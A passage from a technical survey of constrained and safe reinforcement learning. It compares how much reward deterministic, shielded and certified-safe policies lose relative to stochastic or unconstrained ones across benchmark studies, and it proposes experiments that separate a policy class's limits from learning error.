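| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 93% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 49% | 100% |

In Poisoned Apple, the retrained policies avoided the poisoned apples in every run of the source task, although they would have chosen unsafe actions in 7% of the critical states. SafeAdapt excludes such policies because they would act unsafely in states they did not reach, but it earned the same reward on the new task as they did.

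Only the 8×8 grid shows a loss of reward on the new task, and the evidence for it is thin. The reported mean of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.33 are what one failure in eight runs would give, although the paper lists ten random seeds. After adapting, SafeAdapt's agents also sometimes failed to reach the goal on the source task, and their average reward there fell from 1.00 to 0.80 on the 6×6 grid and 0.88 on the 8×8 grid. The certificate covers safety, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that the box may contain no policy that reaches either goal.

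These comparisons measure new-task reward against unconstrained retraining. To measure the reward lost by restricting policies to the certified class, the baseline would have to be the best policy that is safe on the source task. In Frozen Lake, the agent observes which task it faces, so a flexible enough policy could be safe on the source task and still reach the goal on the new one. The 0.12 shortfall on the 8×8 grid therefore comes from the certified box, the network or the training, not from the source-task safety requirement alone.

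## Exact comparisons in small models

In experiments with learned policies, such as SafeAdapt's, the measured loss in reward includes both the loss from restricting the policy class and learning error. When a model is small and its probabilities are known, a solver can find the best policy in each class, which removes learning error. The measured loss is then exact for that model, although the model may only approximate the real problem.

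### Randomised and deterministic optima under partial observability

Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, compare the deterministic and stochastic optima in six test problems. In a partially observable problem, the agent sees only signals that depend on the state, so it acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states. Because there are infinitely many beliefs, Helmeczi et al. keep a finite grid and write every other belief as a weighted average of grid points. The weights serve as transition probabilities in an ordinary CMDP whose states are the grid points.

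The linear program for expected-cost limits then gives the best stochastic policy. For deterministic policies, they add a variable θ that must be 0 or 1 for every time t, grid point k and action a, and require

x(t, k, a) ≤ θ(t, k, a) and Σₐ θ(t, k, a) = 1.

Only one action can then have a positive occupancy at each grid point and time. The 0–1 variables make this a mixed-integer program, which is much harder to solve. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancies add up to 10 and a single one can exceed 1, so the first condition needs a larger bound, such as 10θ.

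| Problem | States | What the budget restricts | Finite-horizon budgets | Infinite-horizon budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 2 | listening before opening a door | 21, 25, 50 | 11.5, 14, 22 |
| paint | 4 | inspecting parts before shipping | 19.5, 22, 50 | 10.5, 12, 18 |
| mcc | 4 | showing web shoppers a random mix of items | 118, 123, 140 | 63.7, 66, 75 |
| query | 9 | using the dearer of two servers | 4.16, 4.47, 7 | 10.32, 11.58, 16 |
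| 4×3 maze | 11 | acting in one particular cell | 0.17, 0.25, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.45, 2 |
| rocksample | 129 | checking rocks with a sensor | 2, 2.1, 2.4 | 5.04, 5.64, 6 |

The horizon T is 20 for the first three problems and 5 for the others, with T − 1 decisions in each. For each problem, Helmeczi and colleagues use 100 starting beliefs at each of the three budgets and report the gap between the deterministic and stochastic optima as a percentage of the stochastic optimum.

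Over finite horizons, deterministic and stochastic policies differed very little in reward in tiger, paint, mcc and query, and more in the maze and rocksample. Over infinite horizons, many deterministic policies did substantially worse than stochastic ones, but the gap in the maze shrank. With only four decisions, an agent that must avoid the maze's costly cell may miss the goal altogether, whereas with unlimited time it can take a longer route for a small penalty. The longer horizon did little to narrow the gap in rocksample.

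They also report that for at least 80% of rocksample's starting beliefs, the deterministic policy earns within 1% of the stochastic one. They do not say which horizon this figure applies to. The average loss could still be sizeable, for example about 10% if the deterministic policy earned half as much as the stochastic one for the remaining fifth of the beliefs.

### Why the tiger problem changes with the horizon

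The finite-horizon policies can depend on time, while the infinite-horizon ones depend only on the belief. The comparison therefore changes both the horizon and whether policies can depend on time, and the tiger problem is simple enough to separate the two effects.

A tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Opening its door earns −100 and opening the other earns 10, so opening a door blindly earns −45 on average. Listening earns −1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening the indicated door after one listen therefore earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After each opening, the tiger is again behind a random door. Opening has a cost of 1 and listening a cost of 2.

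With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never listens has a total cost of 10, so a budget of 11.5 allows 1.5 discounted listens. A deterministic agent that acts only on its belief must either listen every time the doors seem equally likely or never listen. If it listens, it does so at least every second step, which gives at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 discounted listens and a total cost of at least 15.26. At budgets of 11.5 and 14, it must therefore always open doors without listening. A stochastic agent can listen some of the time, and each discounted listen raises its reward by 44 + 0.9 × 38.5 = 78.65.

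| Budget | Best stochastic reward | Deterministic, belief only | Deterministic, belief and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | −332.0 | −450 | −332.0 |
| 14 | −135.4 | −450 | −135.4 |
| 22 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

At the two lower budgets, the stochastic values match those that Helmeczi and colleagues obtain from the linear program of CALP, an earlier grid method they run for comparison. By their percentage measure, the belief-only deterministic class loses 36% at a budget of 11.5 and 232% at 14.

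As in the earlier repeated choice, a deterministic policy that can depend on the time step loses no reward, because it can choose steps that use up the budget exactly. The loss in this problem arises because the policy must be both deterministic and independent of time, not from the infinite horizon alone. Helmeczi and colleagues give a similar explanation for tiger, paint and mcc, where a deterministic policy over an infinite horizon cannot spread its exploration over different time steps.

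The finite-horizon budgets of 21 and 25 also suit deterministic agents. Nineteen decisions incur a cost of at least 19, so these budgets allow two and six listens, and an agent that tracks the time step can use them up exactly. A tight budget can greatly reduce reward without giving stochastic policies an advantage. Here, the average reward in simulation falls from 29 without a limit to −321 at a budget of 25 and −651 at 21.

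### Why rocksample and the maze are exceptions

In rocksample, a robot gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock and -10 for sampling a bad one. A check costs 1 and every other action costs 0.5, so four decisions cost at least 2. At the smallest finite-horizon budget, 2, no agent can check a rock. The remaining policies all have the same cost, and a deterministic one is optimal among them.

The budgets of 2.1 and 2.4 leave 0.1 and 0.4 for checks, but checking a rock with certainty needs 0.5. A stochastic robot can instead check one rock with probability 0.2 or 0.8. A deterministic robot could check only in a situation that arises by chance with at most that probability. But if only checks give the robot new information, its belief follows a fixed path until the first check, so it would make that check on every run or never, and its budget is too small to check on every run. This agrees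 with Helmeczi and colleagues, who suggest that the deterministic robot loses reward because it cannot check a rock and so may not sample it. The grid weakens the effect slightly because its weighted averages add random transitions.

The query problem has similarly small budgets but almost no gap. At a budget of 4.16, the agent can use the more expensive server 0.16 times on average. Each query randomly returns one of three responses, so after a few queries the agent can be in many different situations. A deterministic agent can use the more expensive server only in situations whose probabilities add up to about 0.16. The same thing happened in the left/right example when the agent could observe its position more finely.

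### How exact the comparison is

Both programs use the same grid, so the gap is exact only for the grid model. Without a budget, the grid puts the best finite-horizon reward in the query problem at 23.70, 28% above the exact value of 18.56. The error can be large even in the two-state tiger problem, where the grid method of Helmeczi and colleagues predicts −291.9 at a budget of 11.5, about 40 above the true stochastic optimum.

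In infinite-horizon rocksample, the linear program predicts a reward of 20.57 at the smallest budget, but its policy earns only 3.09 in simulation. A loss of 1% of the predicted reward is about 0.2, or 7% of the simulated reward. Some policies also exceed their cost budgets in simulation, by 27–28% in infinite-horizon tiger and paint and by up to 17% in the finite-horizon maze. Some of the policies being compared are therefore not feasible in the original problem.

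The percentages also depend on how close the reward is to zero. In the finite maze, the predicted reward at the smallest budget averages 0.18, so a loss of 0.01 is more than 5%. In finite-horizon tiger, the corresponding average is −604, so a 1% gap is about 6 units, more than half the reward for opening the correct door.

The time needed to compute deterministic optima is also much less predictable. In a separate timing test with 100 budgets per problem, the mixed-integer solver hit the 1,000-second limit 23 times in tiger and 13 times in rocksample. Of the six problems, rocksample had the fastest linear program to solve, because most of its transitions have a single outcome, but its mixed-integer program was among the slowest.

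### Lyapunov methods and obstacles

Chow and colleagues test their Lyapunov algorithms on a two-dimensional planning benchmark and report that the algorithms balance reward and constraint satisfaction better than common baselines. A course with ten crossings is small enough to calculate by hand, and it shows how the number of obstacles affects such a comparison. At each crossing, the agent earns a reward of 1 for going straight and 0 for taking a detour. Going straight incurs a cost of 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected-cost budget is 2.

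| Method | 2 obstacles | 5 obstacles | 10 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, stochastic or deterministic | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Stepwise surrogate, at most 0.2 per action | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed weight on cost, best feasible deterministic policy | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Lyapunov class, first round | 8.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Lyapunov class, tenth round | 9.8 | 7.0 | 2 |

The stepwise surrogate bans every obstacle, so it loses 2 in each column. The relative loss grows from 20% with two obstacles to 100% with ten.

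As in the left/right example, a fixed weight on cost makes the agent go through every obstacle or avoid them all. With more than two obstacles, only avoiding them all is feasible. A Lagrangian learner, which adjusts the weight during training, can therefore swing between breaking the limit and leaving the budget unused. Chow and colleagues make the related criticism that the method is safe only asymptotically and gives little guarantee that the policies used during training are safe.

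The Lyapunov class in the table uses a baseline that avoids every obstacle and an even allowance of 0.2 per crossing, so the agent may go through each obstacle with probability 0.2. The allowances at crossings without obstacles go unused, so the loss is largest when obstacles are rare. If the agent uses its new policy as the next baseline and spreads the remaining budget evenly again, the unspent budget is multiplied by 1 − m/10 each round, where m is the number of obstacles. With two obstacles, the loss falls from 1.6 after one round to about 0.2 after ten.

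### How often shields change an agent's actions

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* tests its shields in four models with known probabilities: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each is tested with three agents: a greedy agent that maximises reward and ignores safety, a timid agent that prefers safe choices, and a random agent that picks actions uniformly. The main comparison reports the resulting risk and each shield's permissiveness, measured as the share of actions it allows, but does not report reward.

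Six of the twelve combinations of model and agent meet a risk limit of 0.2 without a shield, so an ideal shield would allow all their actions. The table shows the share of these actions that three safe shields allow. The classical shield allows only the safest actions. The two offline shields learn from logged choices, one using the full history and the other only the current state.

| Model and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical | Offline, full history | Offline, current state |
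|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 2.0% | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Corridor, timid | 0.125 | 2.0% | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Power management, timid | 0.063 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Power management, random | 0.131 | 79.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Smaller drone task, timid | 0.014 | 55.4% | 85.5% | 64.0% |
| Larger drone task, timid | 0.016 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The theorems show that for any one safe policy, there is a safe shield that leaves it unchanged. If the log comes from the safe agent, allowing its logged choices never pushes the risk above the limit. The full-history shield's remaining interventions would then come from histories missing from the log, not from a conflict between safety and permissiveness. A current-state shield needs less data because it applies each permission to every history that ends in the same state. This helps in power management, but in the larger drone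 task the current-state shield allows no more than the classical shield.

In the larger drone task, the greedy agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.912, so a shield must block some of its actions to meet a limit of 0.2. The full-history shield lowers the probability to 0.200 and allows 74.3% of the agent's actions, while the classical shield lowers it to zero and allows 16.0%. In power management, a version of the δ-shield, which has no safety guarantee, allows every action of the greedy agent, so the risk stays at 0.479 even when the limit is 0.01.

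Neither the number of excluded policies nor the share of blocked actions determines the reward loss. In the corridor, the classical shield blocks 98% of the greedy agent's actions, but the agent could still reach the goal with the replacement actions.

### The risk-augmented shield in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do measure reward for their 2025 shield, under which the agent declares a risk level for each possible next state. They train agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in six environments:

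- In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from emptying over 40 steps, with at most a 0.1% chance of using its fast setting more than 20 times.
- In two colour-bomb grids, it must reach a coloured zone, with at most a 5% chance of hitting a bomb.
- In two bridge-crossing grids, it must reach the far side, with at most a 1% chance of falling into lava.
- In Pacman, it must collect coins, with at most a 1% chance of meeting the ghost.

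The shielded agents stay within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the four colour-bomb and bridge grids, their reward converges to 1 or almost 1. Reaching the target earns 1 and ends the run, so no policy can earn more than 1, and the reward loss is at most the small shortfall from 1. Finding this bound doesn't require solving the constrained problem exactly.

These four results show that the shield can preserve almost all the reward, but they are a weak test of the choice of class, because any class containing a policy that reaches the target safely enough would do nearly as well. Media streaming is a harder test because safety and reward conflict. The agent's reward there improves during training but stays below zero, the value for a buffer that never empties. Without an exact optimum for comparison, we can't tell how much of this shortfall the constraint makes unavoidable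 and how much comes from learning error.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compare the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that learn to maximise reward and satisfy the constraint at the same time. Both seem to learn the constraint, but neither optimises reward in every environment, and the shielded agent significantly outperforms both. This gap reflects how well the algorithms learn, not what their policy classes can represent. The shield slows learning. In the bridge grids, unshielded PPO converges immediately by heading straight for the target, while the shielded agent takes much longer to find the safe route.

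### What goes with a large gap

The reward gap depends mostly on how the slack in the budget compares with the smallest extra cost that a deterministic agent must commit to. If the budget exceeds every policy's cost, the gap is zero, as in finite-horizon tiger and paint at a budget of 50, where 19 decisions cost at most 38. The gap can also be zero under a budget of any tightness if it exactly covers the actions a deterministic agent would choose, as in finite tiger. Gaps appear when the remaining budget covers only part of the cost of an important action, such as a rock check.

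Slack affects shields differently, because a shield must verify that the whole policy stays within the limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the greedy corridor agent has a risk of 0.125. The full-history shield allows 2.0% of the agent's actions at a limit of 0.05, 20.2% at 0.1 and 96.8% at 0.2.

The number of states does not predict either effect well. The finite-horizon gap is larger in both the 11-state maze and the 129-state rocksample than in the 9-state query problem, and the two-state tiger problem has an infinite-horizon gap of 232%. Among the timid agents, the classical shield allows 98.7% of actions in the largest model and 2.0% in the smallest. For deterministic policies, the number of distinct situations that chance or a clock creates before the costly decision is more informative, because the agent can base its choice on these situations instead of randomizing.

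## Benchmark experiments with learned policies

Exact solvers cannot handle most robots with continuous states and actions, so researchers compare the policies that learning algorithms find. These comparisons measure the reward each method earns in practice, but the results also reflect learning error.

### The usual design

Most of the experiments below use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, or its predecessor Safety Gym. In velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In navigation tasks, it earns reward for reaching a goal or circling a point, and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard or leaves the permitted area. The experimenters set a limit on the average cost per run, train each of several algorithms with a few random seeds, and compare average reward and cost.

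The limits vary between papers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use 10 and 5, Belouadah and colleagues use 25, and Shen and colleagues train policies at limits from 40 to 180. Rewards from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same task.

### ProSh on six tasks

ProSh, the shield that learns its cost estimates from experience, is the certified-safe method in these experiments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build it on TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that reuses stored experience. In each state, the learner proposes at most two actions, to which the shield can add its backup. They train each algorithm with three seeds and compare ProSh with:

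- TD3-Lagrangian and PID-TD3, which also build on TD3 and adjust a weight on cost during training;
- CPO and FOCOPS, which keep each policy update small so that they can predict its effect on cost;
- PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward to discourage overspending.

They report the results as plots and short descriptions, which the table summarises.

| Task | Limit | ProSh's cost | Others within the limit | ProSh's reward |
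|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | always within | PID-TD3, PPO-Saute | similar to PID-TD3, above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | always within | PPO-Saute | below PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point Circle | 10 | within after a few steps | PPO-Saute | above PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Circle | 10 | within after a few steps | PPO-Saute | above PPO-Saute, very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
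| Point Goal | 5 | within on average, with some violations | PPO-Saute | above PPO-Saute, below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | within on average, but not with one standard deviation added | PPO-Saute | above PPO-Saute, slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

On HalfCheetah, PID-TD3 is the most informative comparison for ProSh because both methods build on TD3 and stay within the limit. Their similar rewards provide no evidence that the shield excludes valuable policies on this task. ProSh's lead over CPO and FOCOPS is harder to interpret because those algorithms learn differently.

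PPO-Saute's results differ sharply between tasks. Its limit applies to every run, which is stricter than a limit on average cost. On the two Goal tasks, it stays within the limit but earns almost no reward, while on Hopper it earns the highest reward of any method. In the conference version of ProSh, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show plots only for HalfCheetah and Point Circle, and they describe PPO-Saute as comparably safe but with reduced performance, which does not fit its Hopper result.

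The Hopper result also shows that training affects reward. PPO-Saute's policy meets the average limit, so the best policy under that limit earns at least as much. ProSh earns less than PPO-Saute, and therefore less than the limit allows. CPO and FOCOPS also earn less than PPO-Saute even though they exceed the limit, so the constraint cannot explain their lower rewards.

The near-zero rewards on the Goal tasks have at least two explanations. A limit on every run may leave few policies that reach the goal often, because even a careful robot sometimes touches a hazard. Alternatively, the learner may use up its budget early in training and converge to a policy that hardly moves. The reward and cost curves do not distinguish between them.

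On Point Goal, ProSh earns less reward than CPO and FOCOPS, but both exceed the cost limit of 5. Part of their extra reward may come from the extra cost, so the difference does not measure how much reward ProSh loses because of its policy class. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the algorithms are not always directly comparable.

Differences in training add to the uncertainty. ProSh has its own settings for each task, while the other algorithms mostly use the defaults of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. ProSh's main learning rate is 0.0005 on Hopper but 0.000005 on Car Goal, a hundred times smaller. ProSh also switches to its backup policy partway through every second training run, or every third on the Goal tasks, to improve its cost estimates. Both choices could slow the improvement in reward without excluding any policy.

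The safety theorem does not explain the low costs either. In the full version of the paper, the bound has an extra term for exploration noise, and the experiments add Gaussian noise to the actions throughout training. If noise replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.01 at each step, then with the experiments' cost discount factor of 0.995 this term is about 134, far above the cost limits of 10 and 5. ProSh's safety during training is therefore mainly an experimental finding.

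### Mixing two trained policies

Shen and colleagues test their prediction that mixing two policies earns more reward at the same risk wherever the best single-policy reward is strictly convex in the permitted risk.

In the first test, a simple navigation problem, a point must travel from (0, 0) to (15, 15) past two circular danger zones while random disturbances push it off course. The gap between the zones is only about 0.6 units wide. Both policies have a violation probability of 17%. The deterministic policy goes around the zones and earns an average reward of 0.8667. The flipping policy sometimes takes the shorter route through the gap and earns 1.8259, more than twice as much.

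The advantage lasts until the allowed violation probability reaches about 22%, when a deterministic agent can take the gap on every run without exceeding the limit. The exact size of the gain is less certain because Shen and colleagues find the deterministic policies with a heuristic, and a better deterministic policy might earn more than 0.8667.

In their larger experiments, they extend four safe learning algorithms, CPO, PCPO, P3O and CUP, on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal2 and CarGoal2. For CPO and PCPO, they train policies at a range of cost limits, choose two of these policies and mix their actions. On PointGoal2, the mixture significantly increases reward at the same expected cost, but only where the reward curve is convex. They report similar results for P3O and CUP and for CarGoal2. They show these gains only in plots, using five seeds for CPO and PCPO on PointGoal2 and three seeds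 otherwise.

These experiments compare one noisy policy with a mixture of two, rather than a deterministic policy with a stochastic one, because the original policies already add Gaussian noise to their actions. Shen and colleagues attribute the mixtures' wider confidence intervals to the two sources of noise and suggest reducing the noise.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in that the agent chooses between the two policies at random at every step, rather than once at the start of each run. If one policy passes a hazard on the left and the other passes it on the right, an agent that keeps switching between them could drive into it. The reward and cost of such a mixture need not be weighted averages of the two policies' rewards and costs, so the theorem does not guarantee the measured gains.

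Where a measured reward curve is convex, a mixture of two trained policies earns more reward than a third trained policy at the same cost. This may be because no single policy in the class can do better at that cost limit, or because training went badly there. Mixing raises reward in either case, but only in the first is the lost reward due to the policy class.

### Stochastic and deterministic output heads

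Randomisation can also affect how well a policy copes with errors. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) study agents that learn only from recorded runs. Their model, CDT, is a neural network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions, and from targets for the reward and cost still to come. Its final layer normally outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, but they also train a version that outputs a single action.

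The experiments test both versions on five simulated tasks, with three seeds and 20 runs per seed. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst recorded run and 100 to the best. A cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Task | Stochastic: reward | Stochastic: cost | Deterministic: reward | Deterministic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 89.76 | 0.83 | 94.21 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 89.53 | 0.85 | 89.53 | 1.43 |
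| Car-Run | 99.00 | 0.45 | 101.52 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 73.01 | 0.88 | 76.40 | 1.00 |
| Drone-Run | 63.64 | 0.58 | 68.44 | 1.36 |
| Average | 82.99 | 0.72 | 86.02 | 4.55 |

The stochastic head keeps the cost below the limit on every task, while the deterministic head exceeds it on four and reaches it on the fifth. Most of the deterministic head's average cost of 4.55 comes from Car-Run, so that average exaggerates the typical difference between the heads. Over the other four tasks, the deterministic head's average cost is 1.30.

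In this early result, the stochastic head improves safety, not reward. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a deterministic head is more likely to have a systematic bias that leads it to choose actions unlike those in the recorded data. These errors can accumulate over a run and push the cost above the limit. The theorems describe a different benefit, in which an agent with an accurate model randomises to use its budget exactly.

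The stochastic head also receives a bonus for varied actions during training, but the bonus explains little of the difference. Without it, the head still averages a reward of 82.48 and a cost of 0.74. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the two heads also learn differently. Having the trained stochastic head always take its central action would separate these effects, as in the earlier experiments that switch off noise after training.

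The two heads also incur different costs, so which one earns more within the limit cannot be determined from their rewards. CDT lets users change the target cost after training, so they could lower the deterministic head's target until its measured cost is within the limit, and then compare the rewards.

The same paper also compares BC-Safe and CDT, which both satisfy the limit on every task. BC-Safe imitates only the recorded runs that stay within the limit, and it averages a reward of 71.04, compared with 82.99 for CDT. The difference is small on Car-Run (97.21 for BC-Safe and 99.00 for CDT) but large on Drone-Run (32.73 and 63.64). BC-Safe restricts the training data, which can reduce reward even if the network could represent a better policy.

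### How much reward depends on training

Belouadah and colleagues provide a useful check on how much training alone can change the reward. They compare twelve algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Their own algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction when the cost exceeds the limit, based on how strongly a change in the policy's parameters affects the cost. Without this correction, CSPO reduces to PPO-Lagrangian, so the two methods can search the same class of policies.

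On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian earns a reward of 607 at a cost of 22.6, while CSPO earns 1,692 at a cost of 7.1. Both costs are within the limit, yet PPO-Lagrangian earns 64% less reward. This difference comes from training, not from a safety rule that excludes policies. The results vary widely between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±475 for PPO-Lagrangian's reward.

The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a safe class appears to lose reward. A shielded learner that earned 1,200 on this task would earn almost twice as much as PPO-Lagrangian but 29% less than CSPO. Neither comparison would measure how much reward the shield's policy class loses, because the best attainable reward is unknown, except that CSPO's result puts it at about 1,692 or higher.

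Small violations can distort comparisons too. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earns 27.70 at a cost of 26.8, which is above the limit, and CSPO earns 27.11 at a cost of 24.0. An agent could meet the limit exactly by following the PPO-Lagrangian policy on 36% of its runs and the CSPO policy on the rest. If we treat the reported interquartile means as ordinary averages, this mixture would earn about 27.3, only 0.2 more than CSPO, whereas PPO-Lagrangian alone earns 0.59 more. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty across seeds.

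### Separating excluded policies from poor training

A better experiment would begin with tasks in which the cost limit conflicts with reward. Liu and colleagues suggest checking for this in recorded data by subtracting the best reward among runs at or above the limit from the best reward among runs at or below it. If the result is clearly positive, the most rewarding run is already safe, and a learner may do well by ignoring the cost. If it is negative, unsafe runs earn more, so a safety rule is more likely to reduce reward. They warn that a few lucky runs can distort this check in very random environments.

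The experimenter could then separate the causes in four steps:

1. Use the same base algorithm, network, amount of data and tuning effort with and without the safety rule. For ProSh, the natural baseline is a TD3 learner with equally well-tuned learning rates.
2. Train both versions at several limits and with many seeds, then compare rewards at the same measured cost. Fresh test runs should provide the final figures, so that the choice of policy does not depend on lucky results.
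3. Take the best policy found without the rule that meets the limit, and apply the rule to it. If the rule changes the policy, continue training from the changed version.
4. Repeat the comparison on a version of the task that is small enough to solve exactly.

The third step tests whether training missed a good policy that the rule allows. Suppose the unrestricted learner finds a feasible policy with a reward of 20, while ordinary training under the rule reaches only 12. If the first policy still earns 19 after the rule modifies it, the safe class contains a policy that earns at least 19, so ordinary training under the rule missed at least 7 units of reward.

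For ProSh, the policy also needs a suitable budget for each action. The experimenter can estimate these budgets by simulating the policy after each action and recording the later costs. If the shield still changes the policy, running more simulations can help show whether errors in the cost estimates are the cause.

A low reward after the third step would be harder to interpret. If the modified policy earns only 12, the class may still contain another policy that earns 20. To prove that the class loses reward, the experimenter needs an upper limit on what its policies can earn and a feasible policy outside the class that earns more than that limit. The fourth step can provide both. For example, in a coarse grid version of Point Goal with known probabilities, a linear program can find the best reward under the cost limit, and a separate calculation can find the best reward that the safety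 rule allows. The difference is the reward lost to the safety rule in that model, and any further shortfall of the trained policy is learning error.
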